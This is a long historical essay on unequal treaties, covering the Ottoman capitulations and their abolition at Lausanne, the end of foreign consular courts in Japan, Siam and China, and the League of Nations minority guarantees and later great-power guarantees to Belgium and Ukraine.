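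The Ottoman government saw the sale of berats as a threat to its sovereignty. In 1802 it began offering non-Muslim merchants a license of its own, and according to *The Sultan's Merchants, the Merchant's Sultan*, the number of holders rose steadily. In 1806 it ordered the suppression of the foreign berats. *The Demand for Extraterritoriality* (Artunç and Saleh, 2023) reports that the European powers then signed treaties promising to stop selling berats, but their consuls got around this promise by issuing "letters of protection" instead, which needed no Ottoman approval.

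Writers have claimed that the empire had more than 320,000 of these protected Ottomans, or protégés, in the nineteenth century. Artunç and Saleh checked the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868 and found only 600 to 1,000, or 7 to 8 percent of the local non-Muslims in Cairo and Alexandria. Egypt was a largely self-governing province, so the total for the whole empire remains uncertain, but the Egyptian figures make the old estimate hard to believe. A small number of protégés could still dominate foreign trade if they included the richest merchants.

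Artunç and Saleh also tested why people sought protection. Non-Muslims were more likely to become protégés if they worked or lived among Europeans. When the share of Europeans in a man's occupation rose by one standard deviation, his chance of having protection doubled from a baseline of 3 percent. If European law had simply been better for business, most merchants should have wanted it, but few took it.

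One explanation for why Egyptian merchants became protégés of foreign consulates is that they wanted to know which law would apply to their contracts. Egypt had more than fifteen consular jurisdictions, and a plaintiff had to sue in the defendant's court. An Egyptian with a claim against a French merchant went to the French consul, and if he won, the Frenchman could appeal to a court in Aix, in southern France. By becoming a French protégé, the Egyptian put both sides under the same law. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the censuses do not record contracts.

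### The treaty of 1838 and the request at Paris

By 1838 Sultan Mahmud II needed British support against his governor of Egypt, Muhammad Ali, whose army had taken Syria. The commercial treaty he signed with Britain that year abolished state monopolies and let British merchants buy goods anywhere in the empire. It set duties of 5 percent on imports and 12 percent on exports. British merchants who paid these duties were exempt from the internal duties that Ottoman merchants still owed. The treaty also confirmed Britain's older privileges "now and for ever," and other states soon signed similar treaties.

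The 1838 treaty raised the Ottoman import duty from 3 percent, though people often describe it as a tariff cut. The greater problem was that the Ottoman government could not raise its duties again without foreign consent, even when it was deep in debt. In 1907, after years of negotiation, the foreign powers let it raise the import duty from 8 to 11 percent.

The best chance to end the system by agreement came in 1856. Britain and France had just fought beside the Ottomans against Russia in the Crimean War, and the Treaty of Paris admitted the empire to the "public law and system of Europe." The Ottoman delegate, Âli Pasha, argued that an equal member of that system should not have to accept capitulations. The other delegates agreed that the capitulations needed revision and left the matter to later talks in Istanbul, which changed nothing.

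European governments said they could not trust Ottoman courts to treat their citizens fairly. This was partly an excuse, but Islamic courts did restrict the testimony of non-Muslims against Muslims. The Ottomans set up new courts and adopted commercial and criminal codes based on French law. The European governments kept their privileges anyway. They also judged whether the reforms were good enough, and they had little reason to approve them when doing so would weaken their case for keeping those privileges.

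### When did the Ottomans lose control?

Historians disagree about how much power the capitulations took from the Ottoman state. Genell (2026), in *From Law to Force*, describes the capitulations as a system of legal humiliation that devastated the economy and denied the empire full equality with other states.

In eighteenth-century sources, European merchants claimed immunity from Ottoman justice, yet constantly complained about Ottoman officials who claimed authority over them. Van den Boogert (2005) starts from this contradiction in *The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System*. He concludes that the capitulations operated inside the Ottoman legal system and that Ottoman courts still had considerable control. The authorities could also withdraw privileges from individuals. A review titled *Van den Boogert, Maurits H., The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System* (2024) mentions his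 case of Jirjis A'ida, an interpreter at the English consulate in Aleppo, who faced corruption charges that could justify withdrawing his berat, the document that granted his privileges.

Van den Boogert is more convincing about the period before 1800, and Stefini's evidence from the seventeenth century supports him. European merchants had an obvious motive to exaggerate their immunity, and the orders and court cases show Ottoman officials acting as if they were in charge. But his findings do not refute the account of lost sovereignty for the nineteenth century. By then the balance of power had changed much more than the wording of the old grants. Consuls could issue protection without asking anyone, and the sultan could not set his own customs duties.

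### Why the privileges were hard to withdraw

Under the older capitulations, a foreign ambassador had to ask each new sultan to confirm his country's privileges. The 1740 grant to France was permanent, so the French could insist on the existing text, and the sultan had to offer them something if he wanted to change it.

Most-favored-nation clauses, which promised a state any concession that others received, made such bargains much harder. If the Ottomans had paid Britain to give up its consular courts while France kept its own, Britain could have reclaimed them under any most-favored-nation clause it still had. The Ottomans therefore needed all the powers to give up their privileges together, and each power could refuse to go first. Austria-Hungary in 1909 and Italy in 1912 promised to support an end to the capitulations, in settlements that confirmed their seizures of Bosnia and Libya. These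 promises were of little use while other powers refused to agree.

Some people inside the empire also benefited from the system. A merchant who had paid for protection did not want to lose it, and the consul who had sold it to him made money from the trade. Artunç and Saleh add that Egypt's rulers became more lenient about protection and worked with the consuls to manage conflicts between the courts. So a sultan who wanted to end the capitulations had to deal with some of his own subjects and officials as well as foreign governments.

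### Abrogation and Lausanne

The First World War divided the powers that had upheld the system together. On August 7, 1914, the American ambassador reported fears that the Ottomans would use the crisis to abrogate the capitulations (Morgenthau, 1914, *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State*). On September 9 the Ottoman government, still neutral, announced that the capitulations would end on October 1. Genell describes parades across the empire and newspapers that celebrated "independence" and the end of "slavery." According to Colonist's *Attitude of Turkey* (1914), the government said it wanted only judicial, economic and fiscal freedom and was ready to sign new commercial treaties.

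*Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations* reports that both European alliances protested the abrogation, although most of their members were at war with each other. Germany joined in, even though it had secretly allied with the Ottomans in August. In *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), the US State Department denied that the Ottomans had any right to act alone. Yet in 1870 Russia had used another war to repudiate the clause of the 1856 Paris treaty that kept its warships out of the Black Sea, and the other powers had accepted this within months.

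The Ottoman government went ahead and, Morgenthau reported, closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duties on October 1 without incident. It had planned little beyond that. Two weeks later, Morgenthau wrote that the government was only then arranging how to treat foreigners, and that the interior minister had forbidden their arrest until he and the minister of justice had considered each case.

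The permanent grant of 1740 had lasted 174 years, interrupted only by the war with France. The Ottomans had now stopped honoring it, but the other powers had not given up their claims. Within weeks the Ottomans entered the First World War on Germany's side, and they lost. In 1920 the Allies imposed the Treaty of Sèvres, which restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied states that had never had them. The sultan's representatives signed it, but Mustafa Kemal's rival nationalist government in Ankara rejected it and fought on.

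In 1922 Kemal's forces drove the Greek army out of Anatolia, and the Allies did not want to fight another war to enforce Sèvres. New talks opened at Lausanne in Switzerland that November. They broke down in February 1923, partly because the Turkish delegation refused to accept special judicial arrangements for foreigners. The talks resumed in April, and in July the Allies accepted the complete abolition of the capitulations in Turkey.

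The war had also destroyed much of the system's support inside the country. Many of the merchants who had used foreign protection were Armenian or Greek. The Ottoman government had killed most of Anatolia's Armenians in the genocide that began in 1915, and most of Anatolia's Greeks had fled or had to leave under a population exchange agreed at Lausanne.

Turkey still accepted some temporary limits after its victory. It agreed to keep its customs duties at roughly their 1916 level for five years and to employ foreign legal advisers for at least as long, though the advisers could not act as judges. Egypt, which Britain had occupied since 1882, had won no such war, and foreigners there kept their privileges until a 1937 treaty began to phase them out. The last special courts closed in 1949.

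## Unequal treaties in China, Japan and Siam

In the nineteenth century, Western powers demanded much the same privileges from East Asian states as the Ottoman sultans had granted, but the East Asian states were already weaker than the powers making the demands. Chinese nationalists later called the resulting agreements "unequal treaties" because foreign powers had obtained them by war or threats and China bore nearly all the obligations.

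China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) all eventually escaped their unequal treaties, and unlike Turkey they did not have to win a war first. Ending the foreign courts took Japan about forty years, Siam about eighty and China a century.

### The standard package

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, which began after a Chinese official confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium. In the Treaty of Nanjing (1842), China ceded Hong Kong, agreed to pay $21 million and opened five ports. The two governments worked out the details in a second treaty, signed in 1843 at the Bogue, a strait near Guangzhou. Under the *Supplementary Treaty Signed at the Bogue* ("The World and Japan" Database), British merchants could live and trade in the five ports, but China could confiscate any British ship that traded elsewhere.

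The Bogue treaty also put into force a fixed tariff, with duties averaging about 5 percent of the value of the goods. An American treaty of 1844, which "The World and Japan" Database also reproduces, let China change the tariff only with American consent. Most duties were fixed sums of silver, so inflation reduced them as a share of the goods' value. For example, a duty of 5 ounces of silver on a bale worth 100 ounces was 5 percent, but if the bale's price rose to 150 ounces, the same duty was only 3.3 percent.

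Foreigners were also exempt from Chinese courts. If a British subject strayed too far from a port, Chinese officials could arrest him but had to hand him to the British consul for punishment. Trade rules attached to the treaty put British offenders under British law more generally. Chinese officials did not think they were giving up much, since earlier emperors had often let foreign communities discipline their own members.

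The last part of the package was a most-favored-nation clause in Britain's favor. Britain made no such promise to China.

In 1854 an American fleet under Matthew Perry forced Japan to open two ports. Four years later the American consul, Townsend Harris, persuaded the government of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, to sign a full commercial treaty. He warned that the British and French, who were then fighting China, would soon arrive and demand more. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France signed similar treaties within months. Historians call the five agreements the Ansei treaties, after the Japanese era in which they were signed.

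At first, Japan got better terms than China. It kept its ban on opium, and the *Regulation, Under which American Trade, is to be conducted in Japan* ("The World and Japan" Database) set a general import duty of 20 percent. But the treaties had no expiry date. The British one, the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce*, let either side demand a revision from July 1872, but the old terms remained in force unless both sides agreed to new ones.

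### How rivals became a bloc

Most-favored-nation clauses spread each power's gains to the others. The American treaty with China provided for revision after twelve years. Britain's treaty did not, but Britain claimed the same right and demanded a revision in 1854, twelve years after the Treaty of Nanjing, which China refused to grant. Britain and France soon went to war with China on other grounds. They won, and made China open about ten more ports and allow foreign diplomats to live in Beijing. The United States and Russia obtained most of the same privileges without joining the war.

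In November 1865, British, French and Dutch warships anchored near Osaka, accompanied by an American diplomat. The shogun's government promised in writing to lower its tariff to about 5 percent. The resulting 1866 convention, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle*, calls the expedition the diplomats' "visit to Osaka." According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Tariff Convention*, the four diplomats had received "identical instructions" from their governments. The diplomats relied on a provision for revising the tariff after five years, though the American version applied only if Japan wanted a revision.

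The clauses also weakened China's old strategy of playing foreigners off against each other. China could gain little loyalty from France by granting it a favor that Britain would automatically receive too. But the clauses also benefited China by making it hard for any single power to monopolize its trade.

Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* finds little evidence that the great powers used their consular courts to compete with each other. Britain consulted the other powers about how they would respond to Japan's proposals, and they presented a united front at a conference in Tokyo in 1882. Small states also took part in the system. In 1905 an Ottoman court sentenced a Belgian to death for preparing a bomb that missed the sultan but killed 26 people. Belgium insisted that only its own consular courts could try him, and the Ottomans eventually released him.

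### Japan

The new government that overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name in 1868 made treaty revision one of its main aims. In December 1871 it sent a senior minister, Iwakura Tomomi, to America and Europe with several of its most powerful members. They opened talks in Washington, and two of them went back to Tokyo for proper credentials. Meanwhile, the others learned that any concession they made to the United States would also go to the other powers, which would not have to give anything in return. The mission abandoned the talks and spent the rest of its journey studying Western institutions.

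In 1878 the United States signed a convention with Japan, also in the *Directory and Chronicle*, to replace the 1866 tariff agreement and give Japan control of its customs duties. But it would take effect only if the other powers agreed to similar terms. Britain refused, so the convention never took effect.

Japan was also rewriting its laws. A French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, drafted a criminal code that took effect in 1882. Japan adopted a constitution in 1889, then a national court system and a civil code that was fully in force by 1898.

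Public anger limited what Japanese ministers could offer. In 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* sank off Japan. The British officers and crew took the lifeboats, and all the Japanese passengers drowned. Kayaoglu reports that a British consular court cleared the crew. A second trial, however, sent the captain to prison for three months. The next year the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, had to drop a plan to put foreign judges on Japanese courts in cases involving foreigners. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, tried a milder version in 1889 and lost a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him.

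Japan could bargain with access to its interior, which the treaties restricted. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* ("The World and Japan" Database) allowed Americans at Kanagawa, near Yokohama, to travel only ten *ri*, or about 24 miles, in most directions. Foreign merchants wanted to live and invest inland, and Japan answered that they could do so once they accepted the jurisdiction of Japanese courts. In 1888 it made a treaty with Mexico on these terms and told the other powers that they could have the same access if they accepted the same condition. Britain rejected this conditional reading of its most-favored-nation clause, but Japan did not open the interior.

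Britain gave in on July 16, 1894, and agreed to close its consular courts in Japan after at least five years, while Japan agreed to open the country. The other powers made similar treaties, and the courts closed in 1899. The new treaty with Britain had a fixed term of twelve years from 1899, so Japan could wait and then end it, which the treaties of 1858 had not allowed. Japan gave notice near the end of the term and regained full control of its tariff in 1911.

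### Siam

King Mongkut of Siam had watched China lose to Britain and decided to negotiate. In 1855 he signed a treaty with John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, that limited import duties to 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. Other states soon obtained the same terms.

The exemption grew more serious as Britain and France colonized Siam's neighbors. Their consuls claimed authority over Burmese, Malays, Laotians, Cambodians and some Chinese who lived in Siam. This kind of protection had troubled the Ottomans too, but in Siam the protecting powers had armies across the border. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up the territory east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos.

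Siam then traded land for jurisdiction. In 1907 it ceded three provinces in what is now western Cambodia to France, including the temples of Angkor, and France gave up much of its authority over its Asian subjects in Siam. In 1909 Siam transferred four Malay states to Britain. Britain agreed to let Siamese courts try British subjects, with European advisers taking part, and lent Siam £4 million for a railway. Siam lost a lot of territory, but it had only weak control over much of it, and France had already taken Siamese land without compensation.

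Siam hired foreigners to help reform its laws and deal with the foreign powers. Its first general adviser was a Belgian, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, and most of his successors were Americans. Belgium and the United States had no colonies bordering Siam, so these advisers had less reason to serve the powers that did, though French lawyers also helped draft the new legal codes.

Siam joined the Allies in the First World War in 1917. In 1920 the United States agreed to give up its consular courts and to let Siam set its own tariff if the other powers also did so without compensation. A similar condition had made an American concession to Japan worthless in 1878, but this time the other powers eventually agreed. Francis Sayre, an American adviser to Siam and President Woodrow Wilson's son-in-law, toured European capitals in 1924 and 1925 to negotiate the remaining treaties.

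Siam could set most of its own tariffs from 1927, but foreign consuls were to keep a right to take over some court cases until five years after Siam finished its legal codes. Siam finished the codes in 1935 and, from 1937, negotiated new treaties that ended this right early.

### China

In 1902 Britain promised to give up its consular courts in China once it was satisfied with China's laws, how China administered them, and any other relevant considerations. Britain would judge whether these conditions were met, as it had under the Awadh treaty's clause about good government. The United States and Japan made similar promises the next year.

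China abolished its cruelest punishments, drafted new codes and began to set up modern courts. After 1916, however, rival generals controlled much of the country. A commission of the treaty powers inspected the legal system in 1926 and recommended more reforms before any general end to foreign jurisdiction. The powers benefited from this conclusion, but they had a point, because a good legal code was of limited use in a province whose ruling general ignored the judges.

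By then several powers no longer had these privileges. Germany and Austria-Hungary lost theirs when China declared war on them in 1917, and the Soviet Union gave up Russia's in 1924. Germans went on trading in China under Chinese law. The other powers kept their privileges for almost twenty more years.

A new Nationalist government under Chiang Kai-shek did better with the tariff. The United States recognized China's right to set its own duties in 1928, and Japan was the last major power to agree, in 1930. Britain and China had also nearly completed an agreement on consular courts by the summer of 1931, but they put the talks aside after Japan invaded Manchuria.

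Britain and the United States signed treaties giving up their courts in China on January 11, 1943, when both were fighting Japan alongside China. Japan had announced a similar concession to its puppet government in Nanjing two days earlier. Japan occupied most of the treaty ports, so the Allies could not have used their courts there anyway.

### Why the powers gave up their courts

| | Japan | Siam | China |
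|---|---|---|---|
| First treaty in the pattern | 1858 | 1855 | 1842–43 |
| Last British consular jurisdiction ended | 1899 | 1937 | 1943 |
| Control of most duties regained | 1911 | 1927 | 1930 |
| Main thing it could offer | Access to the interior | Territory | Help in a war |

In *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, Kayaoglu (2007) argues that Western states gave up consular courts once a country had built a state-based legal system. In *Schattenboxen*, a review of Kayaoglu's book, Berchtold (2011) lists the requirements as written codes, nationwide courts and a hierarchy among them. Kayaoglu doubts that power alone explains consular courts. Western states never imposed them on weak Latin American countries, even though foreign merchants there asked for similar protection, and Belgium and Switzerland had rights to such courts in Asia without being great powers.

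This is good evidence of which countries had to accept consular courts. Westerners treated Latin America as part of the "civilized" world and Asia as outside it. But these facts are much weaker evidence of when a country could get rid of the courts.

The legal explanation works best for Japan. Siam also had to reform its laws, but it regained much of its jurisdiction by making concessions before its codes were complete. China is the hardest case for Kayaoglu. He credits Chinese legal reforms between 1927 and 1937 with giving the powers the confidence they needed, but Berchtold points out that by 1943 China was fighting for survival and the Allies were thinking about the postwar order. Legal standards also can't explain when Japan and China regained control of their tariffs. Japan had satisfied the powers about its courts by 1899 but didn't control its duties until 1911, and China regained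 control of its tariff long before it regained jurisdiction over foreigners.

Military victory only partly explains why the unequal treaties ended. Japan's victory over China in 1895 impressed Western governments, but the fighting began nine days after Britain signed the treaty of 1894. Siam was never a match for Britain or France, and China was in desperate trouble in 1943.

Power also mattered because a country had to remain independent long enough to negotiate. Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where Britain lost or gave up its consular courts. The courts ended through negotiation in five of them, and in the other eleven because a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Japan could make itself hard to conquer. Siam survived partly because Britain and France both found a buffer between their colonies useful.

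Divisions among the treaty powers explain much of the timing of when they gave up their privileges. In 1894 Britain was worried about Russia's expansion in East Asia and wanted good relations with Japan. It agreed to give up its courts there before the other powers did, and they then had to choose between keeping their own courts and gaining access to the interior. In 1943 Britain and the United States gave up their privileges in China when they wanted to keep it in the war. But it mattered which powers gave way. The United States could not free Japan from its treaty tariff in 1878 while Britain refused to do the same, and the loss of German and Russian privileges in China did not persuade the remaining powers to give up theirs.

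Legal reform probably helped end the foreign courts because it took away the powers' best public reason for keeping them, but a leading power usually also needed something from the weaker state. Berchtold concludes that the courts ended for different reasons in each of the three countries in Kayaoglu's book (Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire), which is hard to disprove with so few cases.

### What the stronger parties kept

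Western governments seldom broke these treaties openly. Britain promised to withdraw its troops from the Chinese island of Zhoushan once China finished paying for the First Opium War, and it withdrew them in 1846, some months late. The powers usually respected the tariffs and the limits on where foreigners could live, and demanded a new treaty when they wanted more.

Much of this record counts as "kept" by the grades used for other treaties, but it is weak evidence of good faith. The stronger parties had written the treaties to give themselves most of the benefits, so they had little to gain by breaking them. Their conduct is better evidence where keeping a promise went against their interests.

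Britain promised in the Treaty of the Bogue that its consuls would report smuggling to the Chinese authorities. British ships still carried large quantities of opium to China, and British officials did little to stop them. The treaties with Japan banned opium imports. In 1878 the British consular court in Yokohama tried a British merchant, John Hartley, for smuggling opium, but acquitted him on the ground that the ban did not cover medicinal opium. Because British officials judged such cases, Japan could not enforce its reading of the treaty.

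The United States made a more valuable promise to China in 1868, when it agreed to free migration between the two countries. In 1880 it persuaded China to accept limits on new laborers but promised that those already in the United States could leave and return. In 1888 Congress broke this promise with a law that canceled about 20,000 return certificates. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the law contradicted the treaties but upheld it in 1889, as it later upheld the taking of Kiowa land in *Lone Wolf*.

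### Japan's treaties with Korea

Japan imposed unequal treaties on Korea while trying to escape its own. In 1875 it sent a warship to the Korean coast and provoked a fight, then threatened more force to obtain the Treaty of Ganghwa the next year. Korea opened ports and exempted Japanese residents from its courts. Korea also collected no customs duties on Japanese trade until 1883, so its terms were worse than those Japan had accepted from the West.

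The Treaty of Ganghwa described Korea as an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. This apparently generous clause weakened China's traditional claim to authority over Korea, which stood in Japan's way. Japan drove China out of Korea in the war of 1894–95. In February 1904, at the start of its war with Russia, Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territory in return for the use of Korean land for military operations.

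This guarantee lasted 21 months. After defeating Russia, Japan made Korea a protectorate in November 1905. It took over Korea's internal administration in 1907 and annexed the country in 1910. The Korean prime minister, Yi Wan-yong, signed the annexation treaty because the emperor did not.

In an 1882 treaty with Korea, the United States promised to use its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly. Emperor Gojong appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt in 1905, but Roosevelt had already accepted Japanese control of Korea and would not intervene.

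When Japan annexed Korea, it ended the Western powers' consular courts there but promised those powers that it would keep Korea's existing tariff for ten years. Japan took more care over the trading interests of states that could retaliate than it had over the independence of Korea, which was unable to.

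## Minority treaties and outside guarantors

The American promise of good offices to Korea was a weak form of an old device, the guarantee. A guarantor is an outside power or body that undertakes to uphold an agreement, and it might punish a strong party for breaking the agreement when the weak party cannot. Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking its word, and a guarantor could then inflict losses of 30. The state does better to keep its word if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the guarantor will act.

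But the guarantor has a commitment problem too. Signing requires almost nothing of it, while keeping its promise may later mean fighting a war or quarreling with a useful ally for the sake of people who can seldom help it in return.

### The Treaty of Berlin

In 1878, after Russia had defeated the Ottomans, six European powers met the Ottomans in Berlin to redraw borders in the Balkans. The powers recognized Romania's independence, which it had sought, on condition that nobody there would lose civil or political rights because of religion (*The Treaty of Berlin, 1878*, reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook). They had Romania's Jews in mind, because the country's 1866 constitution let only Christian foreigners become citizens and officials treated most Jews as foreigners, even if their families had lived there for generations.

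Romania amended its constitution in 1879 to let Jews apply for citizenship, but only one at a time, with parliament passing a law for each. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress*, Romania sent a diplomat around western Europe that summer to persuade governments to accept this in place of the treaty's terms. Austria did not object. In February 1880 a member of the British Parliament said, in a question recorded in Hansard, that the reform would cover at most 2,000 of about 250,000 Jews. Britain, France and Germany recognized Romania that same month. Germany had delayed largely to make Romania buy out German investors in Romanian railways.

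Once the powers had recognized Romania, they had little left to withhold. *Great Britain, British Jews, and the international protection of Romanian Jews, 1900-1914* (Matikainen, 2006) puts the number of Jews in Romania in the early twentieth century at about 270,000. Nearly all of them still lacked citizenship.

In the same treaty, the Ottoman government promised to carry out reforms "without further delay" in the provinces where Armenians lived, and to protect them from Circassians and Kurds. The powers were to supervise the reforms together, but the treaty set no deadline and made no single power responsible, and the Ottomans did very little. Between 1894 and 1896, soldiers, Kurdish irregulars and mobs killed between 100,000 and 300,000 Armenians, by most historians' estimates. The powers protested and drew up a reform plan, but they did not use force. Britain's navy could not reach eastern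 Anatolia, and Russia, whose army could, did not want a self-governing Armenia on its border.

The guarantee may even have made the Armenians less safe. Some Armenian revolutionaries hoped that violence would prompt the powers to intervene, and Ottoman leaders came to see Armenians as a pretext for foreign intervention. Early in 1914 the Ottomans finally agreed to let foreign inspectors oversee reforms. They dropped the agreement after entering the First World War, and the genocide began in 1915.

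### The League's petition system

The peacemakers of 1919 tried to create stronger protections. According to Szalayné Sándor's *International Law in the Service of the Protection of Minorities*, the fate of Romania's Jews had a decisive effect on the American delegation. The new and enlarged states of eastern Europe contained millions of members of national minorities, and the great powers made these states sign treaties protecting them. Poland signed first, on June 28. It promised its minorities citizenship, equality before the law, free use of their languages, and state primary schools in their own language where they were numerous. Romania resisted signing until December.

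The new League of Nations, an organization of states meant to keep the peace, guaranteed the treaties. The United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947) counts seventeen states or self-governing territories with obligations to protect minorities, from Finland to Iraq. Germany was the only great power among them, and it was bound only in its part of Upper Silesia, an industrial region it shared with Poland.

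A complaint could pass through several stages:

1. **Petition.** Members of a minority could write to the League, but their petition counted only as information. Formally, only a member of the League's Council, its executive body, could bring a case before the Council.
2. **Admission.** The League's secretary-general rejected petitions that were anonymous, used violent language or asked for a minority to secede. The accused government had two months to reply to the others.
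3. **Committee of three.** Three Council members examined the petition in private. They could not come from neighboring states or from states whose people shared the minority's ethnicity. They never heard the petitioners in person or sent anyone to investigate, and usually tried to settle the matter quietly with the government.
4. **Council.** If the committee referred the case, the Council discussed it in public. The accused state sat as a member, and since decisions had to be unanimous, it could block any resolution.
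5. **Court.** In most cases, a Council member could also take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, and the accused state could not refuse.

The League created the committees because Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, pointed out in 1920 that some Council member would otherwise have to accuse another state. No member wanted to do this, and the United Nations later found that none ever began a case on its own initiative.

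From June 1929 to June 1939, the League received 585 petitions and admitted 338. In Hansard (1937), the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, reported that 16 of the 122 petitions admitted between 1932 and 1936 had gone on the Council's agenda. Of the 105 already decided, about two-thirds ended without proof of a breach, and the rest brought the petitioners some satisfaction. *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) quotes a total of 16 petitions reaching the Council in the League's whole history. This must be too low, because Eden's 16 were all admitted after 1931, and Hansard (1931) lists another eight that the Council had decided by April 1931, plus 32 about Upper Silesia under a separate procedure.

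The United Nations was too generous when it concluded in 1947 that governments had generally respected minority rights under the League's system and that no minority had suffered a regime of persecution. In 1930 Polish police and cavalry beat Ukrainian villagers and wrecked their cooperatives and reading rooms, yet the League Council decided in 1932 that Poland had no policy of persecution. In August 1933, fifteen months after Iraq made its promises to the League, Iraqi troops massacred at least hundreds of Assyrian Christians. The United Nations attributed the general respect it found for minority rights mostly to political conditions after the First World War, and much less to the petitions.

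### The Bernheim petition

When the Nazis began to drive Jews out of the professions in April 1933, the League had no authority over most of Germany. Upper Silesia was different because a 1922 convention between Germany and Poland protected minorities on both sides of the new border for fifteen years. According to Chałupczak (2012), Article 147 of the convention also let people there complain directly to the League Council.

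Franz Bernheim, a Jew from Upper Silesia, lost his job at a business in Gleiwitz and moved to Prague. In May 1933, a Jewish organization, the Comité des Délégations Juives, brought a petition in his name. Germany first declared that it had never meant its laws to override its international obligations, and blamed minor officials. The Council's rapporteur on minorities, Seán Lester of the Irish Free State, still recommended that Germany reinstate people who had lost their jobs. Hansard (1933) records that on May 30 the German delegate rejected Lester's report, arguing that Bernheim was not entitled to petition or to raise the general issue.

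The Council sent these objections to three jurists, who dismissed them. On June 6 Germany promised to "rectify" the measures that violated the convention. It then abstained, so the Council could adopt Lester's report unanimously (JTA's *Jews Score Complete Victory Over Germany as League Council Adopts Lester Report* describes the meeting). The French delegate said that a solution limited to Upper Silesia would not satisfy the public, but admitted that the Council could not legally rule on anything else.

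Germany suspended its anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia. Many Jewish officials, lawyers, doctors and employees got their jobs back or received compensation, though officials did not always comply. JTA's *Nuremberg Laws Not to Be Applied in Upper Silesia* (November 1935) reported that the new race laws would not apply there. The convention expired on July 15, 1937, and Germany then extended its anti-Jewish laws to the region.

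Germany had left the League in October 1933 but kept observing the convention for almost four more years, probably because it also protected Germans in Polish Upper Silesia, against whom Poland could have retaliated. Unusually, the convention also had an official in the region, the Swiss commission president Felix Calonder. He handled more than 3,400 minority cases, according to Erpelding, several times as many as the League received under all its other procedures. His opinions were not binding, but complainants did not have to persuade a distant government to take an interest in their cases.

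### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland, and nearly all their inhabitants spoke Swedish. When Finland became independent of Russia in 1917, the islanders asked to join Sweden. Finland refused, and in 1920 it arrested two of their leaders. Britain then brought the dispute to the League of Nations.

In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations awarded the Åland Islands to Finland. In return, Finland accepted terms it had worked out with Sweden. Schools would teach in Swedish, and the islanders could buy back land sold to outsiders. Newcomers would wait five years before voting in local elections, and the governor had to be acceptable to the islands' assembly. Ten states also signed a convention that kept the islands neutral and unfortified.

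The League dissolved in 1946, but the settlement survived. Finland enlarged the islands' self-government in 1951 and again in the 1990s. It cannot change the autonomy law without the consent of the islands' parliament. Finland garrisoned the islands in the Second World War and removed its defenses afterwards.

Finland has kept its promise for 105 years, but only partly because of the guarantor. Finland got the territory it wanted, and the islands had fewer than 30,000 people, so Finland gave up little by granting them self-government. Swedish was already one of Finland's national languages. Sweden was disappointed but did not encourage the islanders to keep up the dispute. The League probably mattered most in 1921, when it gave both governments a decision they could accept without seeming to surrender to each other.

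### Why the League's guarantee failed

The great powers had exempted themselves from the minority treaties. Italy acquired South Tyrol and its more than 200,000 German speakers after the First World War but signed none. Mussolini closed their German-language schools while Italy sat on the League Council and judged how other states treated minorities. Some delegates wanted the same rules for every state. Haiti proposed a general convention on human rights in 1933, but the League took no action on it.

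The bound states saw the system as an insult as well as a burden. In September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, announced that Poland would stop cooperating until the League had a uniform system for all its members. The Soviet Union was about to join the League and take a permanent seat on the Council, where it could have raised the treatment of Poland's Ukrainians. The League did not punish Poland. The number of petitions the League received fell from 204 in the year to May 1931 to four in the year to May 1939.

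France and Britain had little to gain from pressing complaints. France wanted Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia as allies against Germany, and all four had large minorities. Germany was the state most eager to act and the only one to take minority disputes to the Permanent Court. It brought three cases, all about Germans in Poland, and withdrew two.

Germany had motives beyond protecting these people. The United Nations judged that Germany often kept their discontent alive because it hoped to recover lost territory. In March 1938 Hitler told Konrad Henlein, the leader of Czechoslovakia's Sudeten Germans, to keep making demands that the Czechoslovak government could not accept. Six months later, Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take the border regions where the Sudeten Germans lived. When a minority with such a patron complained, its government could reasonably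 suspect that no concession would end the complaints.

### Belgium and Ukraine

Great powers have also guaranteed whole states. In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the independence and permanent neutrality of Belgium. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to help it defend Belgium if the other invaded, and neither country did.

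On August 4, 1914, Germany, which had inherited Prussia's promise, invaded Belgium to attack France. Britain declared war that night. The guarantee gave Britain legal grounds for war and helped unite a divided Cabinet, but Britain also had a strategic interest in keeping Germany from defeating France or controlling the ports across the Channel. In 1887, when Britain was on better terms with Germany, a newspaper close to the government had suggested letting German troops cross Belgium. The promise held for 75 years, and one guarantor then fought for it, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

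Ukraine got much weaker terms. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Russia controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might imply a duty to fight. The signatories promised to consult if questions arose about their commitments, and to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, nineteen years after signing, and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions. When Russia launched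 a full invasion in 2022, both countries sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons but no combat troops, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against itself.

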